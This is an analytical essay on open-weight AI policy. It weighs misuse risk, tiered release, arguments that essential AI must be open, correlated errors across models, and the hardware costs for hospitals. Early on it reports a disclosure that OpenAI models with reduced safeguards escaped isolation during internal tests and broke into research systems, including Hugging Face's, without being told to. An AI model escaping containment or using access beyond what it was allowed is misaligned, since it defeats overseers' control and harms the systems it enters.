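Any protection from restricting weights might not last long. Özcan and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that open models were 5 to 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task. Frank argues that foreign open models will remain available whatever the United States does, and that closed models can give much of the same help. But Frank was discussing biological and chemical weapons, where an attacker also needs materials, equipment and practical skill. Someone attacking software faces fewer physical obstacles, so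 it is less reassuring there that closed models can give much of the same help.

In making their low estimate for 2024, Kapoor and colleagues assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attack and defense. The last assumption looks much weaker now. OpenAI disclosed that during internal security tests, models running with reduced safeguards escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. The incident suggests that publishing the weights of a model with the same abilities could be dangerous. Because OpenAI was testing its own models, the incident doesn't show what existing open-weight models can do.

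The 2024 judgment therefore isn't enough to decide whether to release a model in late 2026. Publishing a model much less capable than those already available probably adds little risk to infrastructure, but publishing one that matches the best closed models at finding and exploiting flaws could add much more, at least until utilities and hospitals have fixed their most serious weaknesses.

Marginal risk also depends on the type of misuse. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models considerably increased the risk of fake sexual images of real people, because users could easily adapt the models to depict a particular person. They caution that their method doesn't weigh risks against the benefits of release and can miss dangers nobody has thought of.

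### Releasing models in tiers

Özcan and colleagues, who work at the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, propose making access depend on how well a developer can demonstrate that a release would be safe. Their proposal amounts to four tiers:

- Most models could remain open for anyone to download.
- For a model that exceeds a risk threshold but has clear scientific value, only approved researchers could download the weights. Medical databases such as UK Biobank already vet researchers in a similar way.
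- Other researchers could experiment with a model in a sandbox, a controlled environment that lets them use it without obtaining the weights.
- A developer would not release a model at all if no form of release were safe enough.

Government AI safety institutes would lead in setting the thresholds and tests. Specialists in fields such as biology and infrastructure would help them identify realistic threats, and security agencies could contribute secret information. Developers would then apply the standards before releasing a model. Özcan and colleagues would like formal international standards eventually, but expect them to develop too slowly to keep up with AI.

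They want common standards because companies now make inconsistent decisions. In 2025, Anthropic said that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek's R1 scored higher on a general index of ability, but anyone could download it. A general score doesn't show how much a model would help a weapon maker, so R1 may have been less dangerous, but outsiders can't easily tell without a shared test.

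The proposal has practical weaknesses. Kapoor and colleagues cite Meta's first LLaMA model as evidence that limits on who may download weights are hard to enforce. Meta gave it to approved researchers in early 2023, and the files soon circulated publicly. A university laboratory is unlikely to guard weights better than OpenAI or Anthropic, so each approved download creates another target for spies. A sandbox avoids this problem but rules out some research. Countries would also have to cooperate, since withholding a model in one country does little good if a developer elsewhere publishes an equally dangerous one.

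The AI Frontiers essay doesn't discuss this proposal, but it raises a more basic objection to precautionary limits. It favors allowing powerful open models by default and restricting one only if there is good evidence of an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Such measures include banks blocking fraudulent payments and companies that make DNA checking orders. The essay also warns that thresholds based on cost or computing power can be arbitrary, and that rules modeled on closed developers' practices are harder for open developers to follow.

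The essay's August 2025 claim that the best models gave malicious users "negligible" advantages is hard to maintain after the security incidents of 2026, but its objection about the burden of proof remains. Both sides could accept independent testing before a release, which the essay suggests governments might require. If the tests were inconclusive, however, Özcan and colleagues would hold the model back until its developer could show that release was safe, whereas AI Frontiers would allow publication until someone could show that it was too dangerous.

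Inconclusive tests may become more common. Axios reports that Anthropic was less confident in its August 2026 risk assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer captured improvements in its models. If evaluators can't measure what a model can do, its weights will stay closed under a rule that requires proof of safety but can be released under one that requires proof of danger.

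Under either rule, the decision would depend on a model's risks rather than on how many hospitals need it. The AI Frontiers essay argues that dependence is a reason for openness. It warns that if the most capable AI becomes indispensable and only a few companies are allowed to hold the weights, everyone else will have to rent it from them, which it calls "digital feudalism".

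## Does being essential argue for making the weights available?

The best-known argument that essential AI must be open comes from Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, for work on neural networks. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, a lecture at Harvard, reasoned roughly as follows:

1. AI assistants will soon handle all our interactions with the digital world.
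2. They will hold all human knowledge and culture, and so become shared infrastructure, as the internet is today.
3. If they are proprietary, a few companies on the US West Coast or in China will control our culture.
4. Therefore, AI platforms must be open source.

At the time, LeCun worked for Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models and stood to gain from this conclusion. His concern is that an assistant's owner could influence what everyone reads, so an assistant that never had an outage would worry him just as much. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, from the same month, he called this concentration of power "a much bigger danger than everything else."

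The first step in LeCun's argument is a forecast about the next ten years. It may be right, but assistants do not yet control most people's news. In the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey, only 1% of people called AI their main source of news, although AI summaries in search results reach far more.

The last step assumes that shared infrastructure has to be open. LeCun gave a historical example in a June speech at the United Nations, as Richardson (2026) reports in *UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*. In the late 1990s, anyone starting an internet service had to buy proprietary machines and operating systems. Within a few years, cheaper open-source software had replaced most of them.

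The internet is also evidence against the assumption. Its standards are open, so anyone can build equipment that connects to it, but many of the services on it are closed and concentrated. Cloudflare carries traffic for about a fifth of all websites, and three companies have 63% of the cloud market. The comparison therefore supports open standards and fair access at least as well as it supports publishing weights.

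### From published weights to shared training

LeCun has since left Meta and become chief science adviser to the AI Alliance, a nonprofit coalition of more than 200 organizations. His basic argument is the same. "No single company or country should determine who can build on it," he said of AI in a June 2026 AI Alliance statement. But he now wants more than published weights. "Most of the world downloads the result," he writes in the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry* (2026), while "almost no one shapes the process."

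French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* recounts how LeCun and others persuaded Mark Zuckerberg to release Llama 2, and how Meta later moved away from openness, leaving Chinese companies in the lead. A country that had planned its services around Llama could keep its old copies but could not make Meta publish the next model.

The AI Alliance launched Project Tapestry in April to share the training itself. Each participant receives a common base model, trains its copy on its own data, and sends back the changed weights but not the data. The project merges the changes into a new base model and distributes it, and the cycle repeats. Each participant can also make and own a version for its own use.

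In September the AI Alliance published the first results, from four sites in India, Australia and the United States. The method worked, and a site could keep training when another dropped out. But for the same total amount of training, merging half as often made the result about a third worse. The Indian site also had more computing power than the Australian one, finished its data first, and took in only a couple of its partner's updates.

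These were small trials. The project plans to train a small model from scratch by the end of 2026. If it can find the money, data and computers, it will then try to train one that rivals the best closed models, no earlier than the summer of 2027. Its organizers consider that last stage essential because, according to the AI Alliance's *Project Tapestry · Workshop Report* (2026), people will keep using foreign models if locally controlled ones are much less capable.

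### The July 2026 letter

The open letter that Microsoft published on July 24, 2026, with Nvidia among its signatories, focuses more on customers than on culture. The signatories warn about single points of failure and argue that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. They also say that a customer with the weights can control its own data, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier.

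They admit that publishing weights carries risks, but argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Defenders do need such models, but don't necessarily need the weights. In June, Anthropic restored access to its closed model Mythos 5, starting with organizations that protect American infrastructure, and none of them had to download it.

The letter responded to a possible US ban on Chinese open-weight models, and many of its signatories have money at stake. The State of AI points out that Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of companies run their own models, and that Microsoft earns money from hosting both open and closed ones. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *通篇不提中国AI的公开信* (2026) adds that many American startups depend on cheap open-weight models. It also notes that a lobbying group signed alongside the two investment firms that led its creation,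 so the letter represents fewer independent opinions than it has signatories.

The 25 initial signatories did not include OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, according to *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't* (Constantin, 2026). By August 2 there were 235 signatories, according to *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). OpenAI and Google have now signed. Anthropic has not signed, but it separately joined Nvidia in opposing blanket bans.

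A closed developer gives up little by signing, because the letter asks governments to support open models and doesn't commit any company to publishing one. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) questioned whether the support was genuine. The signatories' motives don't make their arguments wrong, but support from many companies that would profit from a policy is weak evidence that hospitals need it.

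### Continuity

The simplest reason for a hospital to have the weights is that its supplier can't take them back. A model on the hospital's own servers will still work if the developer goes bankrupt, changes its terms or receives a government order like the one that led Anthropic to disable two models in June. Christopher Nguyen, Project Tapestry's chief architect, calls this "anti-capture". He told the workshop that participants should not have things "yanked" from them "because somebody changed their business model."

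*The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) applies the same reasoning to governments. The paper followed the Trump administration's break with Anthropic over military uses of Claude. Grogan argues the dispute showed that a state will not let a private supplier decide how it may use AI for national security. A government that holds the weights does not need the supplier's continued permission.

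This argument extends to civilian services. If a water utility can't run its pumps safely without a model, the model's developer shouldn't be free to withdraw it at a week's notice. The argument gets stronger as dependence grows, since a utility that could easily manage without the model would lose little if it were withdrawn.

But a supplier's discretion can also protect the public. Anthropic, for example, refused to let the government use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. A government with its own copy of the weights could ignore such a refusal and train away the model's safeguards. Someone might trust a hospital with that freedom but not an army or a police force. A narrower rule could let suppliers refuse certain uses from the start but forbid them to cut off an essential service suddenly.

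An institution needs its own copy of the weights for continuity, but the weights don't have to be public. Grogan's government could obtain them under a contract and keep them secret, as an army would probably prefer. A large hospital chain might negotiate a similar contract.

Public release matters more to institutions that can't get such a contract. A developer may not bother to negotiate with a small clinic, and the developer's government may forbid it to send weights abroad. Under a rule like the US export rule of January 2025, which did not cover published weights, a hospital in Kenya might be unable to buy a private copy of an American model but could still download a public one.

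A downloaded copy protects the hospital only from the developer's decisions. The hospital's government can still order it to stop using the model, as Congress did with DeepSeek's models at the Pentagon. The hospital also still needs computers, electricity and staff to run the model.

### Fixed versions and inspection

A downloaded model doesn't change unless its user changes it, so a hospital can keep using the version it has checked. Customers of a closed service can't count on that, as the 2023 changes to GPT-4 showed. But a fixed version also keeps its flaws, and its medical knowledge gets out of date.

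This benefit doesn't require public release either. A private copy would do, and so would a closed developer's binding promise to keep an old version running. But the developer could run out of money or a government could order it to break the promise, so a hospital that needs the same version for ten years has good reason to prefer a copy.

Inspection is a stronger reason to publish the weights. Public weights let researchers study a model even if neither the developer nor a regulator would have chosen them, whereas a closed model can be tested by a hospital on its own cases or opened further at a regulator's demand. A linguist in Lagos might find that a model misunderstands how local patients describe pain, which the developer hadn't thought to check. The linguist could also find this mistake through a closed service, but the weights would allow more kinds of experiments, and nobody could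 revoke the linguist's access.

### Bargaining power

Publishing weights can help customers who never download them. Suppose a hospital pays a closed developer $400,000 a year, and several hosting companies offer an equally good open-weight model for $500,000. If the developer raises its price much above $500,000, the hospital can save money by switching, once the savings have covered the cost of the move. If the hospital had no alternative, the developer could charge up to whatever the service is worth to the hospital, which might be millions.

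Dependence makes this argument stronger, because customers who can't do without a service will pay much more for it. Unlike the continuity argument, it requires the weights to be widely available, because hosting companies can compete to run the same model only if many of them have its weights, through public release or licenses the developer offers to all of them.

This protection depends on how good the open model is. If the best one makes twice as many mistakes as the closed one in summarizing medical records, the hospital's threat to switch is not very convincing. Published models also become outdated, so customers need developers to keep releasing new ones. Meta's retreat shows that a company may stop when openness no longer suits its business. Another closed developer with a comparable model would also limit prices, so the case for publication is weaker where several closed services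 compete.

### Culture and democracy

Private copies do less to address LeCun's concern about culture. If the Vietnamese government held the only copy of a model in Vietnam, the copy would help it keep services running but would do little for a poet, a minority-language school or an opposition newspaper. Nobody can list in advance all the people who might want to adapt a model, which is a good reason to let anyone download it.

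LeCun compares AI assistants to newspapers: each has a point of view, so a democracy needs many of them. But a diverse press depends on having many owners, and newspapers don't have to let rivals copy their articles. A country with ten competing closed assistants could therefore have enough diversity without open weights. Richardson reports LeCun's reply that most countries can't afford to train their own models. The argument for open weights thus depends on the cost of training, and would weaken if that cost fell far enough.

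The answer also depends on whether people can really adapt a shared model to their own culture. In June, the AI Alliance said that Project Tapestry had made progress in aligning models with Vietnamese culture. In the September results, though, further training on culturally specific material changed how a model answered surveys about values but did not significantly change its behavior in open-ended use. For example, a model might give a typically Vietnamese survey answer about the duties of children, but still give a user caring for an elderly parent much the same advice as before the training.

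This is one early result, and better methods may work. Switzerland, India and the United Arab Emirates already have national models, which LeCun cites as evidence that diversity is coming. But having a national model doesn't mean that people use it, and most may stay with the assistant that came with their phone.

*The Right to AI* (Mushkani, Berard and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader democratic argument. It classifies AI as "societal infrastructure" because AI has a wide impact on society, plays an essential role in daily life and requires collective management. The third reason assumes the conclusion. Someone who thinks private companies should run AI will deny that it requires collective management, so calling it infrastructure can't settle who should run it.

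Their argument from democratic legitimacy is better. People should have a say in decisions that affect them, and AI now influences who gets a loan, who gets into university and what political news people see. Mushkani and colleagues also want to protect "epistemic autonomy", the ability to form one's own view of what is true or valuable. This is close to LeCun's concern.

But Mushkani and colleagues go beyond access and want citizens to help decide what AI is for, what data it uses and which risks are acceptable, through local AI councils, public audits and shared control of data. In the lowest of their four tiers of public involvement, people are consumers who use AI but have no real influence over how it is made. Someone who downloads a free model is in much the same position, though they can modify it afterward. A public agency could give citizens more power by keeping a model's weights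 private and letting an elected council decide how to train and use it. Mushkani and colleagues acknowledge that participation can be merely symbolic if nobody has to act on what citizens say.

### The precedent of open-source software

The letter's signatories compare open weights to open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and share. Such software now runs most of the internet and many government systems, so the fact that a technology is essential doesn't show that it must be closed. Nor does it show that the technology must be open, since hospitals also depend on plenty of proprietary software.

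The Log4Shell flaw shows what can go wrong when essential software is open. It was in Log4j, a free component that records events in Java programs, and it let an attacker take control of a server by getting it to record a short piece of text. Volunteers maintained Log4j, and companies had built it into so many products that some didn't know they were using it. The public learned of the flaw in December 2021, but it had been in the public code since 2013. Anyone could have found it, but people who can read code may not have the time or a reason to check it.

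The second failure was deliberate. Someone using the name Jia Tan spent more than two years doing useful work on XZ Utils, a set of file-compression tools included in most versions of Linux. The overworked maintainer eventually trusted Jia Tan to publish new versions. In early 2024, two of those versions contained a backdoor that could have let an attacker run commands on other people's computers. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that logins on a test machine were taking about half a second too long. Freund traced the delay to XZ Utils and reported the backdoor before it reached most of the computers it could have affected.

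Governments responded to the weaknesses of open-source software with measures that supported its upkeep and left the code public. In 2022, Germany set up a fund to maintain widely used open-source components. In 2023, CISA published a plan to help secure the open-source software that federal agencies and infrastructure operators use. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act of 2024 makes companies that sell digital products responsible for handling flaws in the open-source components they include, and gives lighter duties to the organizations that support such software.

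A similar policy for open-weight models would pay people to test them, warn users about flaws and produce corrected versions. It would probably achieve less, because weights are much harder to understand and repair than code. Huxiu argues that the letter's comparison fails here. Open-source software is supposed to be safer because people can read it, whereas people can test weights but can't read them line by line. The XZ Utils attacker exploited a similar problem by hiding most of the backdoor in test files that looked like meaningless data, where someone reading the code was unlikely to notice it.

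Nobel and colleagues identify a further difference in how people improve open-source software and open-weight models. Intel and AMD both contribute code to Linux so that it works well with their chips, and all Linux users benefit. Outsiders can't contribute to an open-weight model in this way because they can't confidently predict how changing some of its weights will affect the rest of its behavior. They also struggle to find the cause of a fault. For example, a model might overuse the word "delve" because of the kind of English in its training data, but outsiders can only guess without seeing that data.

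Publishing only a model's weights lets an essential service keep a copy, but doesn't give it the means to develop the model much further. If Meta stops improving a Llama model, outsiders can fine-tune it but can't rebuild it, because the training data and code aren't all public. By contrast, a government could have paid other programmers to take over Log4j if its volunteers had given up, since everything they needed was public. A government that wants these advantages of open-source software would need to support models whose training data and code are also public, such as Switzerland's Apertus.

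### Openness and concentrated power

In *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt*, Atkinson (2025) raises two objections to the claims made for openness. Atkinson supports openness in principle and used to be a lawyer for the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit that publishes open models. The first objection is that openness doesn't excuse breaking the law. If a developer infringes copyright when it gathers training data, giving away the finished model doesn't undo the infringement.

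Providers of essential services still have to obey the law. A power company, for example, must follow pollution laws even though everyone needs electricity. Atkinson would exempt only nonprofits doing scientific research, and only if they limited their models to noncommercial use and gave access to verified researchers. An ordinary open-weight model that a hospital downloads from a company would not qualify.

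This objection doesn't refute LeCun or the letter's signatories, who mainly want governments not to ban or restrict open models. But it shows a risk for institutions that rely on a downloaded copy. If a court ruled that a developer had trained a model unlawfully, sites might have to stop distributing it, and a hospital that already had the weights might not know whether it could keep using them.

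Atkinson's other objection is that open-source AI has not broken up the small group of companies that dominate the industry. Nobel and colleagues explain how a company can give software away and still keep control. Google publishes the code of Chromium, which several rival browsers use, but its control of the project gives it great influence over how the web develops. Meta could similarly shape what others built on Llama, because only Meta could make the next version.

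Open weights can also move power from one group of companies to another. If models become free, the profits may go to the companies that sell chips and rent out computers, which helps explain why Nvidia and Microsoft support openness. A hospital would still benefit from being able to move an open-weight model from one cloud company to another, whereas it can use Claude only where Anthropic chooses to offer it.

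## Do open weights make institutions less likely to fail together?

Both sides of the debate over open weights worry that many institutions could fail at once. The signatories of the July 2026 letter attribute this risk to reliance on a few closed models, while supporters of restriction fear an attack that works on every copy of a published model.

Institutions can fail together in two ways. In a failure of availability, a service stops for everyone who uses it. In a failure of judgment, the service keeps running but gives everyone the same wrong answer.

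Running local copies of a model makes hospitals less likely to lose access to it at the same time, because a broken server at one hospital doesn't affect the others. Hospitals that rent servers from the same cloud company lose much of this protection.

Institutions that run local copies of the same model can still make the same mistakes, because every copy has the same weights. If the model tends to miss an early sign of kidney disease, it will do so at every hospital that uses it.

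### Ten hospitals and one missed finding

Farmers who plant only one crop variety, a practice called monoculture, can lose the whole harvest to one disease. AI researchers use the same word when many institutions rely on the same model or closely related ones, and so tend to fail together.

Suppose ten hospitals each have a patient with the same early sign of kidney disease, and each hospital's model has a 5% chance of missing it. On average, 0.5 hospitals (10 × 0.05) will miss the sign, whether or not they share a model. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10 trillion. If they share a model that treats the ten cases alike, that chance is 5%.

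| | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of misses | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that at least one hospital misses the sign | 40% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten miss it | About 1 in 10 trillion | 5% |

Sharing a model therefore doesn't cause more misses on average, but it makes them happen together. This may make little difference to ten patients who never visit another hospital, but it matters more to a patient who wants a second opinion. Two hospitals with independent models would both miss the sign 0.25% of the time, while two hospitals with the same model would both miss it 5% of the time, or 20 times as often.

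### Harm from a shared algorithm

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that monoculture can do harm even in normal conditions, whereas the crop comparison suggests it is dangerous only when something unexpected happens. In their model, two companies each hire one person from the same group of candidates, choosing in random order. Each company can rank the candidates with its own recruiters or use an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both companies the same list.

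If two companies hire using the same algorithm, the one that chooses second gets the algorithm's second choice. If each uses its own recruiters instead, the second company gets its recruiters' first choice unless the first has already hired that person. The benefit of this independent judgment can outweigh the algorithm's greater accuracy.

The proof needs two conditions. When two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, each ranking's first choice must still be better, on average, than its second. The company choosing second must also do better when its competitor ranks candidates less accurately. Under these conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the recruiters and that both companies would rationally adopt, even though they would hire better people overall without it.

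This doesn't hold for every algorithm, since a nearly perfect one would beat the recruiters even if both companies used it. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates how much a hiring market can lose in this way and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a serious risk to the market's overall welfare. The harm comes from companies competing for the same candidates. Hospitals don't compete for correct diagnoses, so the theorem is more relevant to employers than to the ten hospitals.

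*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) looks at people whom every system fails, such as an applicant rejected by every employer's software. It divides their share of the population by the share expected if the systems failed independently. If two hospitals used the same model and it failed 5% of patients, the result would be 5% ÷ 0.25%, or 20.

They then tested whether systems with shared parts fail the same people. Using German credit records and US census data, they found that models trained on the same records generally had more failures in common than models trained on different records from the same source. Building on the same pretrained model had mixed effects. In tests on celebrity photographs, models built on the same pretrained model had fewer failures in common than models trained from scratch, possibly because that model had already learned from a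 much wider range of images.

Fine-tuning all of the shared model's weights led to fewer failures in common than leaving them fixed and training a small classifier on top. Hospitals that fine-tune an open-weight model on their own patients' records might therefore make somewhat different mistakes from one another. But these experiments used much smaller and simpler models than today's chatbots, so the size of the effect could be very different now.

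### Whether different models make the same mistakes

If ten hospitals chose ten different models, their errors still might not be independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this with three sets of data:

- On 12,032 multiple-choice questions, they compared 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time on average. Random guessing among the wrong answers would have produced 13%.
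- On 14,042 questions from a Stanford leaderboard, 71 models agreed on 60% of their shared errors, compared with 33% for random guessing.
- On 1,800 pairs of resumes and job descriptions, 20 models tended to misjudge applicants in the same direction, compared with human ratings.

Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, agreed more often when wrong. On the Hugging Face questions, each similarity raised that agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, even when they came from different companies. A hospital that replaces one leading model with another may therefore get less independence than the change of company suggests.

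The same study simulated companies that each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 companies chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants would be rejected by all of them. When each company used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview. Some of these rejections may have been correct, because the applicants were poor candidates.

Researchers often express this overlap as a number of effective votes. For n models whose errors have an average correlation of r, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical:

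effective votes = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between forecasts by copies of the same model. At that correlation, ten copies are worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. They are worth slightly more than one because models choose their words partly at random, so copies don't always give the same answer. Even nine models from different providers were worth only about two independent judges when they graded other models' answers in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

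Mixing open and closed models doesn't guarantee independence either. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) compared stock predictions by Claude, Gemini and the open-weight model DeepSeek and found a correlation of 0.96, so the three provided barely more than one independent forecast. Stock forecasts probably exaggerate the problem, though, because when an unexpected event moves a share price, even forecasters who reason in completely different ways will be wrong together.

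Medical models can share some dangerous errors even when their weaknesses differ overall. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (2026) tested 34 models and found that dangerous errors were concentrated in a small group of questions. All 34 got one question wrong, and 33 chose an answer that the researchers classed as high-risk. A doctor who checked that answer with several models would have been falsely reassured. But *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared the 100 cases on which each of several models scored worst and found little overlap.

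### Shared flaws or hard questions?

Models may also agree on wrong answers because some questions are hard for all of them. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards with a statistical method that estimates each question's difficulty. Much of the apparent excess agreement disappeared, and some pairs of models agreed slightly less than expected.

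Difficulty alone can cause many joint failures. Suppose one case in ten is hard, and every model misses half the hard cases and none of the easy ones. Each model still misses 5% overall. Ten such models would all miss the same case about once in 10,000 cases, a billion times as often as in the independent example, even though their only shared flaw is that the same cases are hard for all of them.

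Jo and colleagues also show how their correction could hide a real monoculture. When they analyzed only OpenAI's models, the excess agreement almost vanished, because the method classed any question that all those models missed as hard. As they added models from other companies, some of which got those questions right, the excess agreement among OpenAI's models reappeared. They could not tell which explanation was correct for the Stanford leaderboard.

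When every model misses a patient's illness, the patient is no better off if the case was hard than if the models share a flaw, but the remedies differ. If the models share a flaw, a hospital could look for one built differently. Another blood test might help more than another model when the case is hard for all of them.

Choosing varied models has had a small benefit so far. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared groups of models chosen for their different origins with otherwise similar groups. Under majority vote, the varied groups gave 14.4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 15.4 for the others. When four of five models had to agree, the groups showed no clear difference.

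### Many versions of a few models

Open release lets anyone make a new version of a model, but most people start from a few families. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 leading open-weight language models. By March 2026, people and automated software had downloaded them 2.04 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen family accounted for 942 million of these downloads, or 46%, and Meta's Llama family for another 23%.

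New derivatives, which people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a model, are even more concentrated. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. By August, Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, according to TNW's *Qwen is the world's most downloaded open model*. Google's models were next with 82,506, Constellation Research reports. Two hospitals could choose models with different names from different companies and still both be using derivatives of Qwen.

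A broader count shows less concentration. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) covers 851,000 models on Hugging Face, including image generators and other kinds of AI. Google, Meta and OpenAI had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share then fell sharply as independent developers and online communities became more popular. Concentration began rising again in 2025, though DeepSeek and Qwen together had only 14% of downloads of models released in the year to August 2025. Lambert and Brand's narrower count is more relevant to a hospital choosing a language model, but the broader one shows that openness can spread development among many more people.

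Neither count measures how many hospitals use a model. Automated software tests can download a small model thousands of times, while a hospital might download a model once and use it for years. Which family is most popular also depends on model size. Qwen leads among small models, but DeepSeek has 47% of downloads of models with at least 250 billion weights.

Usage data from OpenRouter, a service through which developers send requests to many models, show more turnover. DeepSeek handled as much as 76% of the text processed by leading open models there in June 2025, but 31% by January 2026. Xiaomi, whose model had come out the month before, already had 27%. Tunguz, an investor, found that the lead kept changing later in 2026.

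Openness has therefore given institutions more developers to choose from, and a dominant model can lose its position quickly. But if everyone switches to the new favorite, they will all still depend on one model. A hospital choosing the best or cheapest model has little reason to consider how many others have chosen it. Publishing weights makes variety possible, but variety also depends on some institutions choosing less popular models.

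### The case for one well-tested model

Variety has drawbacks, because ten hospitals with ten models have to test each one separately. Suppose they instead pool their money, test a single model thoroughly, and reduce its miss rate from 5% to 2%. The average number of misses in the earlier example would fall from 0.5 to 0.2. All ten hospitals would still miss the sign together 2% of the time, but fewer patients would be harmed overall. If one hospital found a mistake, the other nine could check for it, and all ten could use the same correction.

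*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the vote often failed to select it. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to using a variety of models, because the vote counted weak and strong models equally. A few strong models might have done better together.

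In their hiring simulation, Kim and colleagues also found that companies made the best hires when they used the latest models, even though a random mix of models would have made less similar mistakes. The gain in accuracy outweighed the loss of variety. However, *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) discusses earlier research showing that many models can be equally accurate overall but give different answers about particular people. Where such models exist, institutions could use different ones without losing overall accuracy.

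Whether institutions should use different models depends partly on how much worse it is for them to fail together than separately. If ten hospitals use AI to draft discharge letters, the most accurate model is probably best for all of them. If they use it to decide which patients to transfer to one another in an emergency, a shared mistake could leave patients with nowhere to go, so using a variety of models may be worth a slightly higher error rate.

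Hospitals that standardize on one open-weight model can still reduce the risk from new versions. If ten hospitals use the model, two could install an update a week before the other eight, so a new mistake would reach only those two at first. In 2025, by contrast, Cloudflare's machines all received a faulty file automatically. Staged updates do not, however, catch mistakes already in the old version.

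To catch a model's mistakes, a hospital needs a check that doesn't rely on the same model, and a doctor may be a better one than a second chatbot. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) notes that doctors make mistakes when they are tired or have recently seen a similar case, while a language model may change its answer when the same facts come in a different order. But models learn from medical texts written by people, so they can also pick up doctors' bad habits. To find out how much protection its doctors provide, a hospital would have to give them and the model the same cases and count how often both get the same case wrong. The doctors should answer before they see the model's response, or they may repeat its mistakes.

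## What does it take for a hospital or ministry to run an open-weight model?

A model's weights are a set of very large files. To use the model, a hospital also needs computers that can hold it, software that connects it to patient records, and people who can repair both. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes releasing a model from giving people access to it, and divides access into resourcing (whether someone can get and pay for the computers), technical usability (whether they have the skills to operate the model) and utility (whether it is useful to them). A clinic with no server, no programmer and patients whose language the model handles badly may be unable to use even a completely open model.

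### Memory and chips

AI chips work quickly only with weights that are already in their own memory, so the whole model has to fit on one chip or on several linked together. The memory needed depends on the number of weights and how precisely the computer stores each one:

gigabytes = billions of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion weights therefore needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 at 4 bits. A model with a trillion weights needs 1,000 gigabytes at 8 bits. Solaiman and colleagues estimate that running a model takes about 20% more memory than the weights alone. The table includes this 20% and shows the minimum number of chips needed for two common Nvidia models, the H100 with 80 gigabytes of memory and the H200 with 141.

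| Weights | Bits per weight | Memory for weights | Memory to run | H100 chips | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 4 | 35 GB | 42 GB | 1 | 1 |
| 70 billion | 16 | 140 GB | 168 GB | 3 | 2 |
| 1 trillion | 8 | 1,000 GB | 1,200 GB | 15 | 9 |
| 2.8 trillion | 4 | 1,400 GB | 1,680 GB | 21 | 12 |
| 2.8 trillion | 8 | 2,800 GB | 3,360 GB | 42 | 24 |

The last two rows are for a model the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot AI released in November 2026. The Chinese technology report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) warns that being able to download such a model is very different from being able to run it. Kimi saves computation by using only about 104 billion of its weights at each step, but the next step may use different ones, so all the weights have to stay in memory.

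Storing a model's weights at 4 bits each instead of 16 rounds them, which can make the model's answers worse. A hospital that plans to use the rounded version should test it, because the developer's published scores may come from a more precise version.

Long documents take up memory too. Solaiman and colleagues calculate that Llama 3.1 405B needs about 123 gigabytes of working memory to handle the longest text it accepts. If ten doctors each submitted a text that long at once, the model would need about 1,230 gigabytes for the texts, more than the 810 it needs for its weights.

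Some useful models are much smaller. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model on their phone, even where there is no signal. A model with 8 billion weights can run on a personal computer.

### The cost compared with a paid service

Solaiman and colleagues put the price of an H100 at about $25,000 in early 2025, and an H200 at about $32,000. At that price, the 24 H200s needed to run Kimi K3.1 Pro at 8-bit precision would cost about $768,000, not including servers, electricity and cooling. Chip prices change quickly, so a hospital buying today would need new quotes.

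The alternative is to pay Moonshot for each use. *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), a summary of the launch on a Korean programmers' forum, gives the price as $2 per million tokens the model reads and $10 per million it writes. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.

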